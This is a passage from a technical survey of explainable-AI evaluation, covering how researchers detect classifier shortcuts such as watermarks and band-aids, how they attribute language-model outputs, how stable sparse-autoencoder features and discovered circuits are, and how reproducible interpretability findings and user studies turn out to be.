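Once a cluster suggests that a model relies on some feature, researchers can change the feature and measure the effect on the predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this effect with a spurious score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that the model does not assign to a given class, add the feature, and calculate the share that the model now assigns to that class. They count a model as relying on the feature if the score is above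 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and every feature they tested.

Comparing the score with that of a neutral change makes it easier to interpret. If a watermark makes a network label 30 of 200 other images as garbage trucks, the score is 0.15. But if a plain patch of the same size does this to 28 of them, the damage to the image explains nearly all of the effect.

Removing a feature is usually harder than adding one. For example, an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath, so the researcher has to invent replacements, and the network may respond to those rather than to the watermark's absence.

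Anders and colleagues added several features that SpRAy had found to every validation image from 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy collapsed when they added the puzzle-piece outlines from the jigsaw puzzle class. The watermark from the garbage truck class had only a slight effect, even though its cluster was clearly separate and the heatmaps were bright on the watermark. The watermark may still raise the garbage truck score without overtaking the score for the right class. Even so, this result is a reason not to treat a clear cluster as proof that a feature matters much to the model.

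In many of the images, the puzzle outlines are the only sign that the picture shows a jigsaw puzzle, so the network is arguably right to use them. An intervention can show that a model uses a feature, but a person has to judge whether the model should use it.

### Correcting the model and testing it again

Anders and colleagues go further with Class Artifact Compensation, which tries to stop a model from using an artefact. If the model did rely on the artefact, the corrected version should be more accurate when the artefact appears in the wrong class. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set may fall slightly, because the artefact helped there.

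The augmentative version adds the artefact to training images of all classes, so that the artefact no longer identifies one class, and then continues training. In the coloured-digit experiment, the original networks were about 99% accurate on a test set with the usual share of coloured images. When every test image had the colour, accuracy fell to as little as 10% for some networks. After the extra training, all the networks did almost as well on the coloured images as on the usual test set.

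On ImageNet, the team compared the corrected networks with control networks given the same amount of extra training on unmodified images. With the puzzle outlines in every image, the corrected network's accuracy recovered to about 50%. The corrected network also did clearly better than its control with the Chinese watermark from the carton class. Correction brought little or no improvement for the garbage truck watermark, as expected if the original network hardly used it.

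The projective version needs no retraining. It changes the activations at one layer as follows:

h(x) = x − v(vᵀx − vᵀz)

- x is the list of activations for an image.
- v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the artefact. It comes from a linear classifier that separates images with the artefact from images without it.
- z is the average of the activations for images without the artefact.
- vᵀx and vᵀz measure how far x and z extend in the direction v.

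The formula replaces the amount of v in the image with the average amount in clean images. Suppose the first activation responds to a band-aid and the second to a skin lesion, with x = (5, 5) and z = (0, 5). If v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 5), which removes the band-aid and keeps the lesion. If the classifier instead learns v = (0.8, 0.6), the result is (1.8, 2.6), which keeps part of the band-aid signal and removes about half of the lesion signal.

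Anders and colleagues tried this on a skin lesion classifier with a test accuracy of 82.15%. In its training data, ISIC 2019, colourful band-aids appear only beside ordinary moles, so the classifier might classify a cancer as harmless if there is a band-aid next to it. They added the band-aid direction to the activations of every training image and then applied the correction. The table shows the average probability of the correct class and of the mole class.

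| Layer | Class | Original | Direction added | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Correct class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | Mole | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Layer 4 | Correct class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Layer 4 | Mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layer 4, adding the direction raised the probability of a mole, as expected if the direction represents band-aids. At the input, adding the direction lowered that probability to zero, so the direction there must represent something else. Yet the correction restored most of the original probabilities in both cases.

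The test tends to succeed whatever v stands for, because the correction subtracts any multiple of v added to the input, so x + cv gives the same result as x for any number c. Success shows that the arithmetic works, but pasting pictures of band-aids beside cancers would be a better test of whether the classifier has stopped using the band-aids.

The team ran a test of this kind on the digits by colouring the images. The corrected networks did better than the originals on coloured images, while a correction along a random direction greatly reduced accuracy.

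A classifier trained on a dataset of faces used shirt collars as a sign that a person was male, and the correction for this went too far. Adding the collar direction at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, and the correction lowered it to 0.40 and reduced overall accuracy. Anders and colleagues suggest that the direction included other features that often accompany collars, such as uncovered ears. A change in predictions after a correction is therefore weak evidence about one feature unless the direction represents only that feature.

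### Watermarks that carry no information

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question whether a bright heatmap supports a claim about the model. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs of each. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points.

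The AUROC scores show that only the first set of networks learned the shortcut:

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The researchers then used deconvolution, IG, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP to explain predictions for the same test images with and without the watermark. For each heatmap, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total absolute score.

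The ratio was typically around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, for all three kinds of training. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received even more of the attribution in networks trained without watermarks than in the other two sets. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, also highlighted it.

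Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out in the image. In another test, they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The images contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But GradientSHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule now assigned a smaller share of the attribution to the watermark's pixels when the watermark was present than when it was absent. IG did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks. IG's result is partly due to the reversal bringing the bright watermark close to the zero baseline.

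They also analysed 1,440 heatmaps of watermarked images together, using singular value decomposition to find the pattern that accounted for the most variation. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method and every kind of training. SpRAy is a different analysis, but this result suggests that it could also group images by a watermark that the model does not use to tell the classes apart.

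The heatmaps in the study may still have correctly shown what affected the output, because a feature can influence a prediction without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks lost accuracy when half of the test images had one, so they evidently responded to it, and a faithful heatmap should reflect that. The balanced networks support the salience argument more strongly, because their scores barely changed with the watermarks. But Clark and colleagues used absolute values, so positive and negative heatmap scores that cancelled within the watermark would still have raised the ratio.

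The study's evidence about SpRAy is also limited because it used one type of network and default settings, including the epsilon rule throughout the network for one version of LRP. Anders and colleagues used a different rule in each part of the network, and they kept the signs and colour channels separate for the digits. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that other network architectures might give different results.

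Salience also cannot easily explain the original horse result, because the neural network was given the same source tags as the Fisher vector classifier, yet its heatmaps formed no clear clusters. LRP works differently on the two kinds of model, so the comparison isn't perfect. The test with the tag on a sports car is better evidence. The 2026 study gives no reason to doubt that test, but it weakens claims that rest only on a cluster and its heatmaps.

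Tests of SpRAy would benefit from a control network trained on balanced data, where the planted feature does not predict the class. The coloured-digit test did not include one. If a planted watermark forms equally clear clusters whether or not it predicts the class, the clusters reflect the images more than the model's strategy.

### Artefacts the user does not know about

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal an artefact to someone who is not already looking for it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. Some networks relied on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others were normal. The table gives the similarity between the bone-age networks' heatmaps and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

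| Comparison | Gradients | IG | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, with the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag-reliant network with normal network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it, somewhat less strongly, when the network doesn't use it (second row). For plain gradients on dog breeds, the score was higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). These results agree with the 2026 results on salient watermarks. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background.

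The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a user would not notice the problem. The numbers alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The heatmaps of the two networks differ, but two normal networks might differ as much, and the user would not know from the difference to look for a tag.

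They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. When the classifier relied on an artefact and nobody had warned them, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew which artefacts to look for, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which tests how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user.

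This is a serious problem when inspecting a few heatmaps, but it applies less directly to SpRAy, which uses all the images of a class, so the analyst does not have to choose one that contains the artefact. If the tag appears in a fifth of the images, some heatmaps will include it, and clustering may group them together. The analyst then has to recognise what those heatmaps share, which is easy for a tag and much harder for a slight blur. If no image in the dataset has the artefact, clustering cannot reveal it directly.

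Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people notice. They first criticised the three similarity measures from 2022, because heatmaps of pure noise scored at least 0.965 on all three in a synthetic test, almost the same as ideal heatmaps.

Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a program to do the user's job. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using small computer-generated images of shapes. The program learned from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind a single heatmap came from. They then measured its accuracy on heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would give 0.5.

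| Artefact | All images | Affected class, without the artefact | Other classes, without the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.590 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.901 | 0.689 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.717 | 0.857 | 0.610 |

The second column of results is the most relevant to the dispute. Even when an image lacked the artefact, its heatmap usually contained information about whether the network relied on the artefact, at least for the class in which the artefact had appeared during training. Cardozo and colleagues agree, however, that people often cannot see this information.

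This strengthens the case for automated analysis but does not directly support SpRAy. The researchers trained the program on networks they had already labelled as relying on the artefact or not, whereas SpRAy has no such labels and compares images within one network. If an artefact changes every heatmap of a class in the same way, the program could learn to detect that change by comparing networks, while SpRAy would produce one uniform cluster. A laboratory with a single trained model and no suspicion about what is wrong with it would have to guess which artefacts to plant before it could use the program.

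## Tools for explaining language models

The classifiers in the studies above return one set of scores for each input. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses the logits to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 predictions, each depending on the tokens before it.

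Many researchers want to explain what happens inside the model as well as which tokens in the prompt mattered. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers search these activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as legal citations. They also look for circuits, which are small subnetworks that they believe perform a particular task. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

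### Attributing an answer to the prompt

An attribution method needs a single number to explain. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns generated text into a number, and they tried several. One choice is the log-probability of the answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Another is the difference between two logits, such as those for "Anna" and "Tom" after the prompt "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". If the word "gave" raises both logits by 2, it gets credit in an explanation of the logit for "Anna" but none in an explanation of the difference.

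*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani and Yang, 2023) describes the functions added in version 0.7 of Captum to apply its general methods to generative models. *Inseq* (2023) presents a toolkit for models that generate sequences, including translations, code and dialogue. Both packages run the model for each output token and match the scores to the input tokens, so researchers don't have to write that code themselves. Inseq takes its gradient methods from Captum, so the two are not independent.

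The user still has to decide how to represent a missing token. Suppose a model reads "The film was not good" and the software removes "not". Deleting the word reverses the meaning, while replacing it with a padding token produces a sentence unlike ordinary text. In Captum's source code, the default replacement is token 0, which many models reserve for unknown words. In GPT-2, token 0 is an exclamation mark, so the default input would be "The film was! good".

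Researchers who want scores for words also have to combine the scores of their tokens. Suppose the software splits "unwatchable" into three tokens with scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, while "film" is a single token with a score of 0.35:

| Rule | "unwatchable" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Largest absolute score | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 1.1 | 0.35 |

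The first two rules rank "film" higher, and the last two rank "unwatchable" higher. Only the sum keeps the total needed for a completeness check. Gradient methods also require an earlier choice about how to combine scores, because the smallest GPT-2 represents each input token as 768 numbers and the method returns a score for each number. Adding these scores takes their signs into account, but taking the length of the vector they form does not.

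Explaining a long prompt by removing one word at a time takes many model runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number by scoring large units of text first and then smaller ones. If a prompt has 10 paragraphs of 10 sentences with 10 words each, removing every word in turn takes 1,000 runs. Scoring the 10 paragraphs, then the 10 sentences in the highest-scoring paragraph, then the 10 words in the highest-scoring sentence takes 30. However, an important word in a low-scoring paragraph is never scored individually.

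### LRP for transformers

Current language models are mostly transformers, whose attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The LRP rules for ordinary layers assume fixed weights, so they do not cover this case. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance equally between the two quantities. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), AttnLRP assigns 3 to each factor, while gradient times input assigns 6 to each. AttnLRP also has rules for softmax and normalisation layers.

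A fixed set of rules matters because earlier papers used the name LRP for less complete versions. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the rule for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main part of each layer.

AttnLRP can run with little more compute than an ordinary gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related version that computes gradient times input in one backward pass, with modified gradients at the attention, normalisation and activation functions. The user chooses which logit to explain and how to add up the scores within each token and word.

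### Features that depend on the random seed

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

- h is the list of activations for one token.
- z contains the strength of each feature, and σ is a function that sets most of these strengths to zero.
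- W₁ and b₁ are the encoder's weights and biases, and W₂ and b₂ are the decoder's.
- ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to make its reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the language model's activation h. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each token, while a ReLU SAE adds a penalty on the total strength of the features.

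In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner for both the encoder and the decoder and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

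By this measure, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had convincing descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that another laboratory's SAE would contain the feature.

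These percentages depend on the kind of SAE. ReLU SAEs had more features in common, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Overlap fell with larger SAEs and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is consistent with the 42%, because they compared only the decoder directions and used a different model and smaller SAEs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

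| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations worst. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, reconstructs them as well as the better TopK SAE and has a third as many unstable features.

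The unstable features seem to matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features also degraded the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate.

Some unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 2/3, so no feature passes the threshold of 0.7. Yet either set can describe any point in the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space covered by the unstable features in one run approximated the space in other runs well, but they acknowledge that this does not prove every unstable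 feature arises this way.

More training does not remove the problem, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A laboratory that trains on much less data can expect larger differences, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good. Two laboratories can therefore have similar reconstruction scores but very different lists of features.

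Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a check similar to the randomisation test for heatmaps. Few features were stable across seeds, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, so the scores alone would not have revealed the instability.

### What SAEBench measures

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by proxies. *SAEBench* (2025) collects these proxies in one package, with a website for browsing the results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how repeatable the scores are by scoring one SAE five times with different seeds. The last column shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise in the scoring:

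| Metric | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature identifies a concept, such as a profession | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a feature predicts when it is active | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | Whether changing some features alters one attribute and leaves others alone | 0.004 |
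| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing 10 features reduces a planted bias in a classifier | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing 50 features for one class affects only that class | 0.083 |

SAEBench also covers reconstruction, the removal of unwanted knowledge, and absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. None of these metrics measures whether the same features recur when training is repeated with another seed.

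The SAE's score for targeted probe perturbation averaged only 0.094, so the noise could hide almost any difference. When Chanin removed 500 features instead, scores on this metric and on spurious correlation removal fell as the SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either metric.

The others also do not reliably separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE with three seeds each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable proxy was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

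*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations built from known features, so researchers can check directly whether an SAE recovers them. These activations serve a similar purpose to the hand-built networks of XAI-Units. Success on artificial data doesn't guarantee success on a real model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails the easier test is very unlikely to pass the harder one.

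### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

A circuit consists of nodes, such as attention heads, and edges, which carry information between them. To test whether a circuit explains a behaviour, researchers ablate the rest of the model, meaning that they replace its activations with uninformative values. They then measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the task with Anna and Tom, known as indirect object identification, a common score is

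faithfulness = (logit difference with the circuit) / (logit difference with the full model) × 100%

The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong name. A score of 100% means that the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's, and a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit in GPT-2. Later researchers have studied this circuit more than any other in a language model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested it with other reasonable settings. They ablated edges instead of nodes, changed the replacement values, and ablated at every position in the text instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. They also reviewed seven earlier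 studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

The value used to replace a component's output can change which parts of the model seem necessary. Suppose the logit difference is a × g, where a is inside the circuit and g is outside it and always equals 1. Replacing g with zero gives the circuit a faithfulness of 0%, while replacing g with its average over many prompts leaves g at 1 and gives 100%. Miller and colleagues found a similar case in a tiny transformer with a known algorithm. One connection carried only information about word positions, which was the same for every input. It belonged in the circuit when its value was replaced with zero, but not when the replacement came from another input.

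Even the order of averaging affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit could match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual prompts.

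### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) removes several of these choices. It supplies prompts for four tasks and pairs them with fixed counterfactual inputs, which are altered prompts that provide the replacement activations. It also separates the data for finding circuits from the data for testing them, and keeps one test set private so that researchers cannot tune their methods to it.

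MIB measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It summarises the results in two scores, separating goals that researchers had both called faithfulness. One score is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the other measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. A circuit with 120% faithfulness does better than a perfect copy on the first score and worse on the second.

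A version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) had the best average results. It estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in activation by an average gradient, as IG does for input features.

However, methods that use counterfactual activations have an advantage on this benchmark. On the name task in GPT-2, the simpler method without IG had a distance from the full model of 0.29 with average activations and 0.03 with counterfactual ones, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test itself uses counterfactual activations. The methods might rank differently if the test used another ablation.

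A second part of MIB tests whether features correspond to steps in a proposed algorithm, such as carrying the one in addition. SAE features did no better than neurons. In one test on Gemma-2, swapping the selected SAE features between two multiple-choice questions had the predicted effect 54% of the time on average, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 76% for directions trained for the task.

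### Whether the same circuit comes back

A search method with a good MIB score may still find different edges when the search is repeated. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 and two small Llama models. They resampled the prompts from the original dataset 100 times, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit each time. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 when they generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, which they did for only two of the three tasks.

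The search settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for a task that involves choosing a later year. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, but they shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Circuits that perform similarly can therefore give different explanations, as can equally accurate trained models. But on the name task, every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so overlap there may be low only because none of the searches worked.

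Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) later proposed CEAP, a method intended to find more stable circuits. When the prompts changed, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so the average circuit for a dataset that mixes templates may change whenever the mixture does.

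*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 across 40 seeds for image classifiers. Its method leaves out parts of the network whose importance is uncertain, which makes high overlap easier to achieve. It is unclear whether the approach would work as well on language models.

### Many prompts and independent laboratories

SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, which rarely makes sense for text because the fifth word of one prompt has little to do with the fifth word of another. Templates avoid this problem by putting names and verbs in the same positions. SAE features also make prompts comparable, since each feature has the same direction in every prompt. Paulo and Belrose counted how often each feature was active over 10 million tokens. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, an open library for finding circuits that supports several search methods and types of ablation.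 On a tiny model, it ran one popular search much faster than the official code, which makes repeated searches more practical.

These tools make stability easier to measure, but in each of the 2026 studies of features and circuits, a single team changed the seed, data or settings and compared its own results. The studies do not test whether independent laboratories would get the same result. Such laboratories would probably differ in several of these things at once, so their results could agree less than one team's results do.

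Shared materials can also make findings look more consistent than they are. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why another team could match features so well between neighbouring layers.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition based on MIB, which is the nearest thing to a comparison between groups. Participants made significant gains in locating the steps of proposed algorithms, and the public leaderboard remains open. The competition lets groups compare methods on the same models and data, but it ranks the methods by score, and two groups could get the same score with circuits that share few edges.

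## What repeat attempts have found and what a study must record

A leaderboard shows which method scores best on fixed data, but not whether a published finding holds when someone else repeats the study. Five of the studies described earlier revisited a published finding, with mixed results. Kokhlikyan and colleagues confirmed the low rank correlation for IG in the randomisation test, while Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the GPT-2 circuit depended heavily on the settings. Gerasimov and colleagues again found that some SAE features changed with the seed, but a smaller share than originally reported. The other two are the test of SpRAy on coloured digits and Bensmail's rebuilt study of genes and resistance to radiation.

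The gene study shows why a repeat attempt has to check the explanation as well as the model. Bensmail's models were almost as accurate as the original, but their gene rankings barely agreed with one another. A laboratory that compared only the AUROC might have counted the study as repeated.

Most of these teams wrote their own code or used new data, so in ACM's terms their work is closer to replication than to reproduction. This makes it harder to find out why their results differ from the published ones. Running the original code first helps. If it returns the published number and a new implementation does not, the model file and the data are probably not the cause, and the team can focus on the new code and its settings.

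These five cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Researchers tend to revisit papers that are famous or that they already doubt, and papers with public code are much easier to rerun. Someone who fails to reproduce a published result may also suspect their own mistake and never write up the attempt. Repeat attempts published through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge and the journal *ReScience C* are not a random sample either, because volunteers choose which papers to rerun.

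### Finding out why two results differ

Sarpong and Commey propose an order of checks for two attribution methods that disagree, and it works equally well for two runs of one method:

1. Confirm that both explain the same output and score the same features.
2. Compare the baselines and the rules for filling in missing features.
3. Compare each result with a more precise version of itself, for instance with more integration steps.
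4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference.

For IG on the function x₁x₂ from earlier, the second check would detect a difference between baselines of (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the third would detect the error from using only five steps.

The list omits a check of the software. Two laboratories can use the same output, baseline and number of steps but still run different code. This probably happened when two packages gave conflicting IG maps for the same heart recordings.

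### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

A repeat attempt also needs a definite result to compare with, but many papers offer only a few example explanations that look convincing. Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that one in three of the papers they reviewed relied only on such evidence.

The share is much higher among papers that apply explanation methods to a practical problem. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 such papers from 2016 to 2022 that described their models as explainable or interpretable. They counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the explanations, including a case study, as an evaluation, but 152 of the papers (81%) had none.

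In their breakdown, 16 of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method evaluated it (33%), compared with only 19 of the 138 that used SHAP, LIME or a combination of existing methods (14%). One possible reason is that people who use a popular library assume its developers have already tested its methods. But a test on one model does not show that the same method is faithful on another.

Mainali and Weber included only open-access papers that referred to SHAP or LIME, and one person read them all, so the exact percentages may not apply to the rest of the field.

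*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for more work on the foundations of explainability, used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

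The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. The 25 answers were also sampled at random across all the questions, so they provide very little evidence about the error rate for any one question, such as the one on faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents could give more than one answer to many of the questions:

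| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% | 10 |
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Used quantitative metrics | 35.3% | 12 |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% | 8 |
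| Found it unclear how to choose the method's parameters | 26.5% | 9 |

Even if these 34 people were a random sample, the first figure could be anywhere from about 37% to 69% in the wider population. They probably were not, because people who find explanations useful may be more willing to answer such a survey. The answers suggest that a library's convenience affects which method people use. Someone who is unsure how to choose the parameters will probably keep the defaults.

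Concern about reproducibility seems to be fairly recent in this field. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected the open problems named in 58 papers, most of them surveys. By their count, one paper raised reproducibility and 23 raised the need for more formal definitions and measures. Reproducibility may have been part of the concern in some of those 23 too, since results are hard to compare without agreed measures.

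### The cost of repeating a user study

Repeating a study with human participants also means recruiting and paying new people. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, are unusual in publishing an estimate of the cost. They showed participants pictures of two kinds of abstract animal and asked which attributes, such as colour or leg position, a network used to tell the two kinds apart. Because they generated the pictures themselves, they could change one attribute at a time and measure how much the network relied on it.

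In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a grid of pictures sorted by the network's output. Counterfactuals showed how a picture would have to change for the network to change its answer. Concept explanations highlighted regions of example pictures. Participants gave the right answer 80.8% of the time with the grid, 84.5% with counterfactuals and about 32% with concepts. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the grid and counterfactuals was not statistically significant.

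Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000, including preliminary studies and software licences. They estimate that repeating both this study and a smaller one with 50 people would cost about £2,500 without the licences, or roughly £8.60 per participant. Comparing a single new explanation with the grid would cost about £1,400. A second team can avoid much of the original expense by reusing the finished design, which went through more than ten pilot studies.

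A repeat of the same size could still fail by chance. With counterfactuals, 82.3% of participants correctly identified colour as relevant, compared with 59.2% with the grid. If the true difference is that large, the repeat would have roughly an 86% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. Effects that reach significance in a small study are often overestimates, so the true difference may well be smaller and the chance of success lower.

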